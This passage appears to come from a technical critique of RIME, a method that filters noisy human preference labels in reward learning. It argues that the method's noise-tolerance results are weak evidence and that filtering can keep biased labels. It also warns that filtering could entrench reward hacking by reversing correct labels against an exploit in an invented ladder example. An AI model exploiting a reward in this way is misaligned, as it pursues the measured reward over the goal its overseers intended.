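This would be hard to believe if the errors had been random, since 100 labels with 40 per cent reversed carry less than 3 bits of information in total. The students' errors must have followed some pattern. They may have erred mainly on pairs that were almost equal, or judged the flips by a different standard that worked equally well. In either case, the 40 per cent figure is weak evidence of how much random noise RIME can tolerate. Cheng and colleagues call for simulated errors that are closer to those people make.

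Filtering does not protect against an annotator with a consistent bias. If contractors always prefer ball contact to points, the model soon fits their choices with low loss, and the filter keeps those labels. It would instead discard the few labels from someone who judged by the score.

The filter could interfere with fixing reward hacking, which depends on labels that contradict a confident reward model. In the invented ladder example, an annotator who prefers the clip with the key is right, but the model gives that choice a probability of only about 0.002 per cent. RIME's rule would reverse the label and train the model to assign the exploit an even higher reward.
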